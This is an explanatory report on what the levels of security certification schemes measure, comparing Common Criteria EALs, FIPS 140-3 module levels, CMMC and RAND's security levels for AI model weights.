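# What the levels of tiered security certification schemes measure

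## What a certified security level is and what it can tell a reader

A security certification scheme consists of published requirements and rules for checking whether a product, computer system or organisation meets them. Many schemes sort the results into numbered levels, from lower to higher. In each of these schemes, one main property increases from level to level. This property, called the scheme's axis in this report, differs from scheme to scheme. A level number is therefore narrower than a general measure of security.

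Levels measure different things in different schemes, as four examples show. Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating IT products, contains seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EAL1 to EAL7), which mainly grade how deeply an evaluator examined a product. *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019) sets out the US federal standard FIPS 140-3, whose four levels specify the protective mechanisms a cryptographic module (the hardware, software or firmware that performs cryptography inside a defined boundary) must have. The US Department of Defense (2024) bases the three levels of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) on the sensitivity of the government information a contractor holds. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, proposed five Security Levels (SL1 to SL5) for developers of advanced AI, which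 differ in the class of attacker a system can likely thwart.

### Four questions about one server room

Suppose a server room holds one valuable file. Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022) uses nearly the same case. Its example of an asset is the contents of a file or a server, and a data centre is one place the asset might be. An owner who wants to know how safe the file is can ask four questions.

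- How thoroughly did someone examine the room? The owner may have walked round it with a checklist, or a laboratory may have taken the lock apart and spent three weeks trying to get in.
- What protections does the room have? It might have a steel door and a guard, and the disk might be unreadable without a key.
- How sensitive is the file? The same disk could hold a canteen menu or a list of police informants.
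- Whom could the room keep out? A bored teenager is one answer and a foreign intelligence service is another.

Two systems can have the same protections even though one was checked more thoroughly, which gives its owner better reason to trust them. According to the Department of Defense, CMMC contractors at Level 2 (Self) and Level 2 (C3PAO) must meet the same 110 security requirements. Level 2 (Self) contractors check their own compliance, while an outside firm, called a CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organization (C3PAO), checks the others.

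A laboratory can also examine a weak protection closely. It could spend a year establishing that a bicycle padlock does everything its maker claims, and bolt cutters would still cut through the lock.

The sensitivity of the file can change while the room stays the same. If the owner replaces the list of informants with next week's menu, the door, the cameras and the laboratory's report don't change. A scheme that grades by sensitivity therefore sets how much protection the owner should have, and someone has to check separately whether the owner has it.

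Whether the room could keep someone out depends on its protections, but also on the attacker and the date. Suppose a researcher publishes a way to open that make of lock with a magnet. The room hasn't changed, and the laboratory's report is still an accurate account of what the laboratory did, but a thief who would have failed before would now succeed. Someone has to infer whom the room could keep out from knowledge of its protections and a judgement about what attackers can do, rather than observe it directly as they could the number of cameras.

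In practice the four answers tend to be correlated, since people with sensitive files buy better locks and pay for closer examinations. You can therefore often guess one answer correctly from another, but the guess will be wrong when, for example, a weak lock has an expensive report or a vault holds only a menu.

### Functionality, assurance and scope

Security functionality is what a product or system does to protect itself, such as encrypting data or checking a user's identity. Assurance is the grounds for confidence that this functionality works as claimed. The distinction is central to the Common Criteria, under which the owner of an asset has to show that its controls are both correct and sufficient. Controls are correct if they work as claimed, and sufficient if working as claimed would counter the threats. A control can be correct but insufficient, as the padlock in the laboratory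 is for most purposes.

According to a note in the same document, the security objectives and functional requirements cover the threats, and the assurance requirements play no part in this. More assurance about the padlock means better evidence about the padlock. A product that meets its assurance requirements is less likely to contain mistakes that an attacker can exploit, so a deeper examination does indirectly improve security somewhat, but it cannot supply a protection that the designer left out.

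An assessment also has a scope, which is the part of a product, network or organisation that it covers. Two certificates at the same level can cover very different amounts of the same building. Under the Common Criteria, an evaluation may cover a whole product, part of one, or several products together, and a document called the Security Target must state the boundary. The standard forbids presenting the evaluation of a part as the evaluation of the whole.

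Everything outside that boundary counts as the operational environment, and evaluators assume it is as it should be. For instance, a Security Target may assume that nobody will connect the product to an untrusted network, and evaluators do not test this. In one of the standard's own examples, the Security Target requires that administrators do not behave maliciously. The buyer can write penalties into the administrators' contracts, but the evaluation does not cover whether they are honest. This matters a good deal for the server room, because an employee with a key is one of the more likely thieves.

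CMMC sets its boundary by where protected information can go. *Acronyms and definitions*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), defines the assessment scope as all the assets in the contractor's environment that will be assessed against the requirements. A machine is out of scope only if it does nothing to protect the systems that handle the information and cannot process, store or transmit the information itself, either by its nature or because it is separated from those systems. So a contractor cannot keep protected information on an unassessed laptop and call the laptop out of scope. Under the Common Criteria, the laptop might instead count as part of the environment, outside the evaluation.

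### Who writes the rules, who checks and who relies on the result

A scheme involves at least three roles. Someone writes the requirements, someone assesses against them, and someone relies on the result without having seen the evidence. For the Common Criteria, government bodies from twelve countries contributed to the 2022 text, which they own jointly with ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations. An evaluation authority runs each national or regional scheme and monitors the quality of the evaluations, which laboratories carry out. The buyer, called the "risk owner" in the standard, relies on the result.

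An entry in *Current certifications*, a list kept by the Swedish security firm Combitech, gives an example of this arrangement. OpenText Corporation developed a product for checking users' identities and also sponsored its evaluation, meaning it requested and supported the work. Combitech's evaluation facility carried out the evaluation, and the product was certified at EAL3 plus one additional requirement. The entry names no customer, although the certificate is meant for customers.

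The Department of Defense both wrote the CMMC rule, borrowing most of the requirements from other federal documents, and relies on the results. When a contract carries a CMMC requirement, the department's contracting officers award it only to a bidder that has a passing result at the required level and has affirmed that it still complies. RAND published its levels in a research report to help companies' security teams and policymakers. The levels have no assessor of their own, and RAND does not certify anyone against them, although someone could one day do so.

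An organisation carries out a self-assessment itself, while an independent assessor carries out a third-party assessment. In the ISO/IEC 17000 definitions, reproduced in *Attestation* by the European data-infrastructure initiative Gaia-X, a first party issues a declaration and a third party issues a certification. A note to the definitions adds that neither statement is in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

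The Department of Defense began CMMC in 2019 to move away from letting contractors vouch for themselves, though the revised programme still accepts self-assessment at Level 1 and for some contracts at Level 2. The programme records a status as a level and an assessment type, so someone who learns only that a contractor is "at Level 2" doesn't know whether the contractor assessed itself.

Independent assessment has limits, because the people who depend on the result usually do not pick the assessor. A contractor that needs a C3PAO hires one and can choose it from a marketplace, and OpenText sponsored the evaluation of its own product. Other bodies protect the people who depend on the result by supervising the assessors. In the Common Criteria this is the evaluation authority, and in CMMC it is a single accreditation body that authorises the assessing firms. How much a third-party certificate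 adds to a careful self-assessment depends heavily on how well these bodies supervise.

The 2022 Common Criteria warn purchasers that an evaluation has meaning only in the context of the security properties the evaluators examined and the methods they used. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the edition of the text published this May, contains the same warning. A buyer who sees only "EAL3" knows neither the properties nor the methods.

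### A level is a rank

Cooper and Schaffer describe the FIPS 140-3 levels as "increasing" and "qualitative", which is most of what one can say about levels in general. Levels form an ordinal scale, so Level 4 ranks above Level 2, but the scale has no unit for measuring the difference. The seven EALs could be renumbered 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 50 and 51 without losing any information, because the standard's only claim for the sequence is that each level represents more assurance than all lower ones. Ratios and differences between the numbers therefore have no meaning. Level 4 is not twice Level 2, and a company with one product at each of those levels does not have an average of 3 in any useful sense.

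Steps between neighbouring levels need not be equal. In CMMC, for example, Level 1 has 15 requirements, Level 2 has 110, and Level 3 adds 24 more for a total of 134, so the first step is 95 requirements and the second is 24. These counts are a poor measure of security, since one requirement may call for a written policy and another for rebuilding a network, and the 24 added at Level 3 come from a publication on enhanced protection. But they do show that the scheme's designers choose the size of each step.

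The levels do not always put products in order. The OpenText product holds EAL3 "augmented with ALC_FLR.3", a requirement on how the developer handles flaws found after release. None of the seven EALs includes that requirement. A rival product with a plain EAL4 went through a deeper examination of its design, but its evaluation did not cover how its developer handles flaws. Neither set of requirements contains the other, so the scale does not rank the two products, and a buyer has to decide whether the deeper design examination or the check on flaw handling matters more.

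Levels also divide up things that vary continuously. RAND bases its SLs on five categories of attacking operation, which it describes as thresholds along a continuum of capabilities. Two attackers in the same category may differ more in capability than two on either side of a threshold.

### Model weights

Such a server room may hold the weights of an AI model, the learned numbers that encode its abilities. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model with only computing power and the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal. The thief avoids the much larger expense of training. RAND cites a reported $78 million to train GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. Because the thief only copies the file, the owner still has it and may not notice the theft. The owner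 can't disable stolen weights the way one can change a stolen password. The thief can duplicate them at will, and the developer can no longer monitor or restrict their use. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It also observes that once a model is public, securing any particular copy has no further value. After a breach of most systems, an assessor who overrated their protection can correct the mistake and the owner can recover some of what was lost, but with weights the correction comes too late to help.

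## Common Criteria levels: how deeply a product was evaluated

The Common Criteria keep security functionality and assurance in separate catalogues, and ISO/IEC compose the seven EALs only from the assurance catalogue. Part 2 of the standard, the functional catalogue, describes things a product can do, such as controlling access to files (the FDP_ACC family) or performing cryptographic operations (FCS_COP). ISO/IEC intend it to cover the security functions that many IT products share. Part 3, the assurance catalogue, describes what evidence a developer must provide and what an evaluator must do with it.

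A developer lists in the Security Target the functional and assurance requirements it has chosen from the two catalogues. It can choose them individually or adopt a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product, such as a smart card. An EAL specifies only the assurance requirements, and the list of functional requirements can be long or short. "Certified at EAL4" therefore means that evaluators assessed whatever functions are listed in the Security Target to EAL4.

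Part 3 of the Common Criteria groups its assurance requirements into families, and within a family, higher-numbered components are more demanding. In the independent-testing family, ATE_IND, component 1 has the evaluator test whether the product conforms to its specification. Component 2 has the evaluator also repeat a sample of the developer's own tests, and component 3 all of them. An Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) is a fixed selection of components, with at most one from each family. In Part 5 of the 2022 edition, EAL1 takes components from 13 families, EAL4 from 24 and EAL7 from 26. EAL7 uses the same families as EAL6 and differs only in requiring higher components in five of them.

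The 2022 text still describes the current levels. ISO/IEC issued a new edition of Part 5 in April 2026, but its final draft lists updated terminology and corrections as the main changes and has the same table of levels.

### What evidence each level adds

EAL1, "functionally tested", requires almost nothing from the developer. The evaluator takes the product as a customer would receive it, reads the manuals, tests it against its specification and searches public sources for known weaknesses. The Security Target can simply list the functional requirements without deriving them from threats. Part 5 recommends this level where the threats are not serious, and states that an evaluator should be able to do the work without the developer's help.

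At EAL2, the developer must supply a basic description of the design and the results of its own tests. The evaluator repeats some of those tests and carries out a vulnerability analysis. The developer must also show that it delivers the product to customers securely. None of this should take more effort than good commercial practice. EAL3 extends the developer's tests to more of the security functions and requires controls on the development environment, to give some confidence that nobody tampered with the product while it was being built.

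EAL4 is the first level at which the developer must make available the "implementation representation" (source code, or the equivalent for hardware) of all the security functionality. The evaluator examines a subset of it. EAL4 is also the first level at which the design documents must describe individual modules. According to Part 5, it is the highest level at which evaluating an existing product line is likely to be economical. A developer aiming for EAL5 has probably planned for it from the start.

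The three highest levels require some of the evidence to be in semiformal or formal notation. At EAL5 the developer describes the product's interfaces and design semiformally, in a notation with a restricted syntax and defined meanings, because ordinary prose is too easy to interpret in different ways. EAL6 adds a formal (mathematical) model of selected security policies, and the developer must map all of the code to the design. EAL7 adds formal specifications and a formal presentation of the high-level design, and the evaluator repeats all of the developer's tests instead of a sample.

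The high Common Criteria levels require formal verification of the specification but not of the implementation, according to Beckert and co-authors, cited by Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues at Masaryk University. The official name of EAL7, "formally verified design and tested", is therefore easy to misread as meaning that the product has been mathematically proven to work. A programmer can still translate a proven design into faulty code, and at EAL7 testing and code review have to catch the fault.

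### Few functions, high level

The US scheme, run by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), certified Windows 2000 at EAL4 in 2002. NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) lists many security functions, including access controls, auditing of user actions, encryption of user data, single logon and support for virtual private networks. By contrast, a small box that only lets data pass in one direction between two networks could have no user accounts, audit log or encryption.

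The box can reach EAL7, but Windows realistically cannot. According to Part 5, EAL7 is in practice limited to products with tightly focused security functions that suit extensive formal analysis. A 2004 blog post repeats an estimate by the security writer Bruce Schneier that Windows 2000 had 60 million lines of code, and nobody knows how to formally analyse that much code. A product with one function can therefore rank three levels above a product with dozens, because evaluators could analyse it more thoroughly.

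Developers also have a reason to claim less. *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers* (Persson, 2024), a training course from the evaluation company atsec, advises that any nice-to-have feature in the Security Target must be good enough to pass, and that every extra platform means more testing. A developer on a fixed budget can reach a higher EAL by leaving functions out of the claim.

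A product's level can also change without any change to the product. Microsoft confirmed that Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 had received an EAL1 certificate from the Australian scheme while a US evaluation at EAL4+ was still under way. Microsoft's *Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 are Common Criteria Certified at EAL4+* records that the second evaluation succeeded. Moving from EAL1 to EAL4+ required evaluators to examine more of Windows, but it did not require any new protections.

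### The tester gets stronger too

EALs mostly grade the depth of examination, but one of the families that rise with the level, vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN), also takes the strength of the attacker into account. Its higher components require the evaluator to search more and to imitate a stronger attacker. The Common Criteria rank attackers by attack potential, a points score for the effort an attack needs.

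| Level | Vulnerability component | Attack potential the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | AVA_VAN.1, vulnerability survey | Not stated in the level's description |
| EAL2 | AVA_VAN.2, vulnerability analysis | Basic |
| EAL3 | AVA_VAN.2, vulnerability analysis | Basic |
| EAL4 | AVA_VAN.3, focused vulnerability analysis | Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5 | AVA_VAN.4, methodical vulnerability analysis | Moderate |
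| EAL6 | AVA_VAN.5, advanced methodical vulnerability analysis | High |
| EAL7 | AVA_VAN.5, advanced methodical vulnerability analysis | High |

The attack potential in the right-hand column rises with the depth of examination at most levels. The exceptions are EAL3 and EAL7, where the evaluator sees more evidence than at the level below but imitates the same attacker.

They differ much more once a developer uses the "+" suffix, which means that the developer has augmented the EAL, either by adding a component from a family outside the level or by swapping in a higher component from a family already inside it. The developer must justify the addition and may not remove anything in exchange, because the standard does not recognise an EAL with a component missing.

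The plus sign does not show what the developer added. One EAL4+ product may have added ALC_FLR.3, the flaw-handling requirement that the OpenText product also met, and been tested against Enhanced-Basic attack potential, the same as for plain EAL4. Another may have replaced AVA_VAN.3 with AVA_VAN.5 and been tested against high attack potential, two grades above. The second product has passed a harder test of resistance to attackers than a plain EAL5 product, though the EAL5 evaluators saw a more rigorous design description. A buyer who cares mostly about break-ins should check the AVA_VAN number before the EAL.

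From EAL5 upwards, the levels also restrict how the developer may build the product. According to Persson's slides, EAL1 to EAL4 place no requirements on design. At EAL5 the security functionality must be modular and well structured internally, and at EAL6 it must also be layered and simple. The purpose is still assurance, since an evaluator can follow a simple design more easily than a complicated one. Simple designs also tend to contain fewer mistakes, so a higher level here can bring a better product as well as better evidence about it.

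### Does a higher EAL mean a more secure product?

The best-known criticism of the idea followed the Windows 2000 certificate. Microsoft (2002) announced the certificate as the result of a "multiyear, multimillion-dollar commitment", and its press release quoted Richard Clarke, chair of the President's Critical Infrastructure Protection Board, as saying that such evaluations help buyers judge the security capabilities of products. Jonathan Shapiro, an operating-system researcher at Johns Hopkins University, disagreed. His *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* argued that experts had long called Windows security hopelessly inadequate, and that a rigorous government certification had now confirmed it.

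Shapiro's main argument concerns the functional half of the Security Target. Microsoft had chosen the Controlled Access Protection Profile, whose requirements come from a 1985 US Defense Department standard. The profile is intended for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and for threats from inadvertent or casual attempts to get in. It excludes determined, well-funded attackers. In plain English, he wrote, this meant that nobody should connect such a system to the internet, run e-mail on it or install software from anyone they did not trust completely.

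The official record supports Shapiro on the substance. NIAP describes the expected setting as "a relatively benign environment", in which administrators are trustworthy and competent, physical access is controlled, and one management controls the whole network. Users may misbehave, but all of them have clearance for everything on the system. Almost no office computer in 2002 met those conditions. Shapiro added, in fairness to Microsoft, that no more complete operating-system profile existed at the time and that commercial Unix systems were no better.

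His second argument, that EAL4 is a paperwork exercise in which "essentially none of the code is inspected", is wrong about the rules. *Windows 2000 declared secure* (Hughes, 2002) quoted the standard's own text, under which the analysis draws on a subset of the implementation. *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, a 2004 blog post, made the same correction at more length. The component for examining code, ADV_IMP.1, also appears in the entry for Windows 2000 on sec-certs, a website that extracts data from certification documents. NIAP's account of the testing also contradicts the paperwork claim. The evaluators installed five configurations, ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on each, and wrote further tests where they thought Microsoft's coverage was thin.

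The complaint is still partly valid. The evaluators decide how much of the code to sample and are instructed to keep sampling if the first sample raises concerns. In a system of 60 million lines, even a sample that is large for people to review is a tiny fraction of the code.

Even an EAL7 certificate against the same profile would have left Windows buyers no better off, because the profile didn't fit their needs. Shapiro gives the example of someone who needs a program that paints the screen black. A rival program that reliably paints it red could get an EAL4 certificate and would be useless to that person. He accepts that a higher EAL is better when two systems are evaluated against the same profile and that profile fits the buyer's needs, and in that narrow form the claim that a higher EAL means more security is sound.

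ROCA is a more awkward case for the scheme because a benign-environment clause cannot explain it. This flaw in how certain certified chips generated cryptographic keys allowed attackers to recover the private keys that such chips exist to guard. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) lists it with two other key-recovery flaws, Minerva and TPM-Fail, among the critical vulnerabilities found in certified products with high assurance levels. If the key generator lay inside the boundary of the evaluation, then evaluators examined it closely and missed the fault.

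An evaluation might miss a hidden weakness in a product's keys because a weak key encrypts and decrypts exactly as a sound one does, so the product passes every functional test. Repeating all the developer's tests instead of a sample would not reveal it. Finding the weakness takes someone who studies the keys themselves and suspects a pattern. More design documents help with that only if someone who reads them knows enough to suspect the problem.

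A flaw in a chip can also affect the cards built on it, because card makers build certified products on certified chips and the card's evaluators rely on the chip's earlier evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues therefore also trained a model to trace which certificates refer to which others, so that owners can find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects a product through one of its parts. Identifying the affected products had been laborious because the information was spread across thousands of loosely structured documents.

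Determining whether flaws are rarer at higher levels requires data on many products. Janovsky and colleagues collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the Common Criteria's official portal, together with the reports and Security Targets, and matched them to the US National Vulnerability Database. That database lists the product configurations each vulnerability affects. The researchers compared these with the certificate titles by text similarity, and accepted a match only if the vendor was identical and the main version numbers agreed. They tuned the similarity threshold on samples hand-labelled by experts until nearly 90% of the matches were correct.

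The study found that particular security requirements are associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is some evidence that evaluation works as its designers intended. It also suggests that the individual requirements, which a buyer can look up in the Security Target, matter as well as the overall level.

This evidence is correlational and has several weaknesses. About one in ten matches is wrong. A stricter threshold would have reduced these errors but missed more true matches, and a product with no match in the database looks the same as one without known flaws. The database contains only flaws that somebody found and reported, and people look harder at popular software than at obscure hardware. The effect of certification level is also hard to separate from that of product type. An earlier study examined only certificates at EAL4+, about 40% of the total at the time, and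 Janovsky and colleagues judge its results relevant only to smart cards and integrated circuits, which differ significantly from other product categories. If smart cards have fewer recorded flaws than operating systems, the reason may be the type of product rather than its certification level.

### What an EAL claims about flaws

Defenders of the scheme reply that an EAL records what evaluators did, on one configuration, by one date, and was never meant to predict flaws. Windows 2000 was certified with Service Pack 3 and a single later patch, so the certificate did not cover a machine with the following month's patches. NIAP states that its report is not an endorsement and carries no warranty. According to the 2004 blog post, people who compare products by EAL alone are misusing the framework and should read the Security Target.

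This reply is correct as an answer to the Windows criticism. The profile and its assumptions were public, and anyone who read them could see that they ruled out internet connections.

The reply is weaker against ROCA, because from EAL2 upwards a level does include a claim about flaws. The vulnerability analysis has to demonstrate resistance to attackers of a stated attack potential, which is high at EAL6 and EAL7. Persson's course describes assurance in one place as proof of the "absence of exploitable security vulnerabilities" and in another as verifying that no exploitable vulnerabilities are found. Evaluators can do only the second, because they search with a certain level of skill for a certain amount of time. Finding nothing is evidence of absence in proportion to how good the search was.

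The defender's reply holds only in part. Janovsky and colleagues estimate that an evaluation takes months or even years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. If products at higher levels had no fewer flaws than others of the same type, buyers would have no basis for the extra confidence they pay for. An EAL doesn't predict the flaws in any one product, but for "assurance" to mean much, the level has to be related to flaws on average.

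### Certificates without an EAL

Some US certificates no longer show an EAL. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* lists BAE Systems' operating system STOP 8.8.2, certified in September 2023, with "PP_OS_V4.2.1" in the field for the level, which is the name and version of a protection profile for operating systems. sec-certs lists assurance components but no EAL for a 2019 certificate for Printer Logic Web Stack, a print-management server.

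This partly answers Shapiro's complaint, because a reader can use the name of a profile to find the list of functions that evaluators checked. The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria supports the practice with a rule called exact conformance, which bars an evaluation from going beyond the profile it claims to meet. The rule also bars a developer from augmenting an EAL, so the developer cannot use a plus sign to stand out from competitors with the same profile.

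Profile-based evaluations give up depth. The components listed for the print server include ATE_IND.1 and AVA_VAN.1, the same as at EAL1. The entry for STOP also has ATE_IND.1, while Windows 2000 had the more demanding ATE_IND.2 in 2002, two decades earlier. That difference doesn't establish that Windows 2000 was the more secure of the two. Profile-based evaluations can prescribe specific tests for each function (called evaluation activities in the 2022 edition), and a few well-chosen tests may find more than a general instruction to sample. But profile names are not ranked, so a buyer cannot use them to compare an operating system with a firewall.

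The European Union has its own Common Criteria scheme, EUCC. The *Documents* page of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, shows EUCC certificates from October and December 2025, each with its certification report and Security Target, so buyers can check what the evaluation covered. In November 2025 ENISA also published an interpretation of ADV_SPM.1, the formal security model component, for the move to the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria. Only EAL6 and EAL7 include that component.

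## FIPS 140-3 levels: which protective mechanisms a cryptographic module must have

FIPS 140-3 covers a narrower range of products than the Common Criteria. A cryptographic module can be a chip, an encryption card in a server or a software library, and its level applies only to what lies inside the module's boundary.

The US Secretary of Commerce issued FIPS 140-3 in 2019 (Federal Register, 2019). The standard contains few technical requirements of its own and instead refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, according to *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST adjusts the international text through its SP 800-140 publications, one of which replaces ISO/IEC's list of approved algorithms with an American one. ISO/IEC caution that conformity does not imply that authorities will accept one another's compliant products,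 so a buyer can't assume that Level 3 in one country's programme will count as Level 3 in another's.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759, turns the requirements into assertions, statements that must be true of a module at a given level. For each assertion, it lists what the manufacturer must document and what the tester must do. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) describes the process as conformance testing. An accredited laboratory works through the assertions, then a joint US and Canadian body, the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. The test methods are meant to be objective and consistent between laboratories, which leaves less room for the open-ended search for weaknesses that Common Criteria evaluators carry out from EAL2 upwards.

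### Eleven areas and one overall level

The requirements fall into eleven areas:

- Module specification: what the module consists of, where its boundary runs and which approved functions it offers.
- Interfaces: the paths by which data and commands enter and leave.
- Roles, services and authentication: what each kind of operator may do, and how the module checks operators.
- Software and firmware security: how the module detects changes to its own code.
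- Operational environment: the operating system on which the module's software runs.
- Physical security: the casing and whatever reacts when someone opens it.
- Non-invasive security: defences against attacks that leave the casing intact, such as working out a key from the chip's power consumption.
- Sensitive security parameter management: how the module generates, moves, stores and erases keys and similar data.
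- Self-tests: the checks the module runs on itself.
- Life-cycle assurance: how the manufacturer designs, tests and delivers the module.
- Mitigation of other attacks: defences against anything the other areas leave out.

A module has a level in each area and an overall level, which cannot be higher than its lowest area level. NIST's *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009), an early version that NIST later retired, did not offer software modules Level 3 in some areas, so no software module could exceed Level 2 overall.

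Suppose a laboratory rates an encryption card at Level 3 in ten areas. In the eleventh, authentication, it rates the card at Level 2, because the card checks that an operator knows the administrators' password but not which administrator is typing. The card is a Level 2 module, because its lowest area rating sets its overall level. A card rated Level 2 in all eleven areas is also a Level 2 module, although its casing may be much easier to open. A buyer who cares mainly about the casing should therefore look up the rating for physical security.

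The overall level is the lowest of the eleven area ratings because the levels are only ranks, so an average would not be meaningful. Using the lowest rating also fits how attackers behave, since one who finds the casing hard to open will try the password. But a weakness outside the eleven areas does not lower the overall level.

### What each level adds

The table below follows a 2019 summary of the standard by atsec, the company behind Persson's course. It shows the two areas where the levels differ most clearly, along with the rules for keys that people enter or take out by hand.

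| Level | Physical protection | Operator authentication | Keys moved by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | Logically separate roles only | Plaintext allowed |
| 2 | Opaque covering, evidence of tampering | By role or by identity | Plaintext allowed |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or coating, response when covers or doors open, protection from probing, protection or testing for abnormal conditions | By identity | Encrypted, split between people or sent over a trusted channel |
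| 4 | Tamper-detecting envelope that responds to intrusion, built-in protection against abnormal conditions, defence against induced faults | Multi-factor | As at Level 3 |

The 2009 draft states that a Level 1 module does not protect its secret keys, and it recommends the level for places where the owner already provides physical security, network security and administrative procedures. The module's parts must be of ordinary commercial quality, and its software may run on an unevaluated operating system.

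A Level 2 module must show evidence of tampering. The draft's examples are a coating or seal that an intruder must break to reach the keys, and pick-resistant locks on covers and doors. A broken seal doesn't protect the key, and it is useful only if someone inspects the module afterwards, so an unattended machine in a remote cabinet gains little from it.

Level 3 modules must respond to tampering. The draft describes circuitry that erases all unencrypted secrets when someone opens a cover, and also calls for protection against probes pushed through ventilation slits. A thief could still take the module, but the keys should be erased. Level 4 extends detection from the covers and doors to an envelope around the whole module, so that drilling through the side triggers the same response as opening a cover.

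A chip running outside its normal voltage or temperature range can make errors, and an attacker can sometimes work out a key from them. At Level 3, the manufacturer must either build in environmental failure protection, which keeps the module secure under such conditions, or have testers push the module outside its normal range and show that its security holds. Level 4 requires the built-in protection, as well as defences against fault injection, in which an attacker causes errors deliberately.

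Authentication also becomes stricter at each level. A Level 1 module only has to keep its roles and their services logically separate. Level 2 requires at least role-based authentication, which establishes that someone may act as, for example, the crypto officer, who initialises and manages the module. Three colleagues could share that officer's password, so Level 3 requires the module to identify the individual and check that this person may take the role. This also makes it possible to find out later who did what. Level 4 requires a second kind of proof, so a stolen password is not enough on its own.

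### The encryption is the same at every level

A Level 4 module does not necessarily encrypt more strongly than a Level 1 module, so "mechanism strength" would be a misleading summary of this axis. ISO/IEC state in the 2025 edition that the cryptographic techniques are identical at all four levels. The 2009 draft required at least one approved security function even at Level 1, and a Level 1 software library and a Level 4 hardware device can run the same algorithm with the same key length.

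According to the CMVP manual, US federal agencies treat data encrypted with an unvalidated module as if it were unencrypted. For an agency's compliance, going from no validation to Level 1 therefore matters more than any later step up.

Higher levels mostly add protection for the keys. The level doesn't change the mathematics an attacker must defeat to decrypt a copied file, but it can determine whether someone who steals the module gets the key, which may be readable at Level 1 and erased at Level 3.

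Some of the requirements that increase with level are for assurance, meaning they give better evidence about the module but do not themselves add a mechanism such as a lock or a sensor. The manufacturer must do functional testing at Levels 1 and 2 and low-level testing at Levels 3 and 4. Levels 3 and 4 also require an automated system for tracking versions of the module's components, and Level 4 requires documentation of the conditions that must hold before and after each component runs. For non-invasive security, atsec's summary lists documentation of the defences at Levels 1 and 2 and testing of them at Levels 3 and 4.

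Level 3 requires either environmental protection or environmental testing. A manufacturer can add a protective mechanism or provide evidence that its module does not need one, and get the same rating either way. The requirement therefore mixes two properties, the presence of a mechanism and demonstrated resistance without one.

NIST has changed this mixture over the years. According to the notes to the 2009 draft, NIST dropped the FIPS 140-2 requirement for a formal model at Level 4. A 2007 draft proposed five levels, but NIST then went back to four.

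### How sensitive the data is and where the module stands

The designers considered the sensitivity of data when they drew up the levels. NIST's description of the 2012 edition mentions low-value administrative data, million-dollar funds transfers and data that protects lives, as well as places where a module may have to work, from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location. These factors are reasons for choosing a level, but the laboratory does not measure them. ISO/IEC leave the owner to assess the risks and choose a suitable module.

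A module's location can affect its physical security more than its level does. A Level 1 library on a server in a guarded building, with locked racks and escorted visitors, may be safer from thieves than a Level 3 device bolted to a lamp post. The device on the lamp post needs the higher level because its surroundings provide so little protection. If buyers choose sensibly, many high-level modules will be in dangerous places, so counting break-ins by level would make the higher levels look worse than they are.

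### What the level leaves out

FIPS 140-3 levels do not correspond to classes of attacker. Some requirements name techniques, such as probing and fault injection, from which a reader can infer that a Level 4 module should cope with someone who uses them. But the effort a technique takes depends on who uses it and how well. The 2009 draft describes the physical mechanisms at Level 3 as having "a high probability of detecting and responding to" attempts at direct access, without specifying the attacker. A burglar with a screwdriver and a laboratory with ten identical modules to practise on would probably succeed at quite different rates. The Common Criteria's attack-potential score is at least meant to distinguish between such attackers.

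An attacker with an insider's help may not need any technical attack. Someone who bribes the crypto officer can log in as that officer, although at Level 4 the bribe must cover both authentication factors.

Suppose the owner of the server room from the start of this report encrypts the valuable file and keeps the key in a Level 4 module, which decrypts the file whenever an authorised application asks. An intruder in another country takes over the application and requests the file. The request passes the module's checks, so the module decrypts the file. The intruder now has it, although nobody has touched the casing and the key has never left the module. NIST wrote in the 2009 draft that using a cryptographic module does not ensure the security of the overall system, and ISO/IEC give a similar warning in the 2025 text.

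An encrypted USB drive is a harder case because the drive a thief steals looks like what the laboratory examined. For example, a drive might be built around a chip with a Level 2 validation. A program on the owner's PC checks the password and, if it is correct, sends the chip a fixed message that unlocks the drive. Anyone who learns the message can unlock the drive without the password, and if the manufacturer used the same message in every drive, a customer who learned it from one could unlock them all.

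The validation could still be accurate about much of the chip, which might use an approved algorithm correctly and have an opaque coating that shows any attempt to scrape it off. But the password check runs on the PC, so if the manufacturer drew the boundary around the chip, the testers had no reason to examine the program. Arguably, they should have refused to accept a fixed message as proof of an operator's role. The simplest remedy is a boundary that includes the password check. A buyer can look for this in the module's security policy, which describes the rules under which the module operates.

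A module can also have a weakness inside its boundary that is unrelated to its level. The ROCA flaw, for example, made certain certified chips generate weak keys, which a better casing cannot prevent. atsec's summary has the same entries for random bit generators and key generation at all four levels. Low-level testing at Level 3 might conceivably expose such a fault, but the rating for the seals and sensors is no reason to expect it.

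### Which edition counts now

Older certificates refer to FIPS 140-2. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, last updated in March 2025, gives 21 September 2026 as the date for moving the remaining FIPS 140-2 validations to a historical list, although its timetable gives 22 September. The programme stopped taking new FIPS 140-2 submissions in April 2022. Agencies may still buy and use modules from the historical list for existing systems. NIST describes the major technical changes between the two standards as few, and a Level 3 module's physical protection does not weaken when its validation moves to the list.

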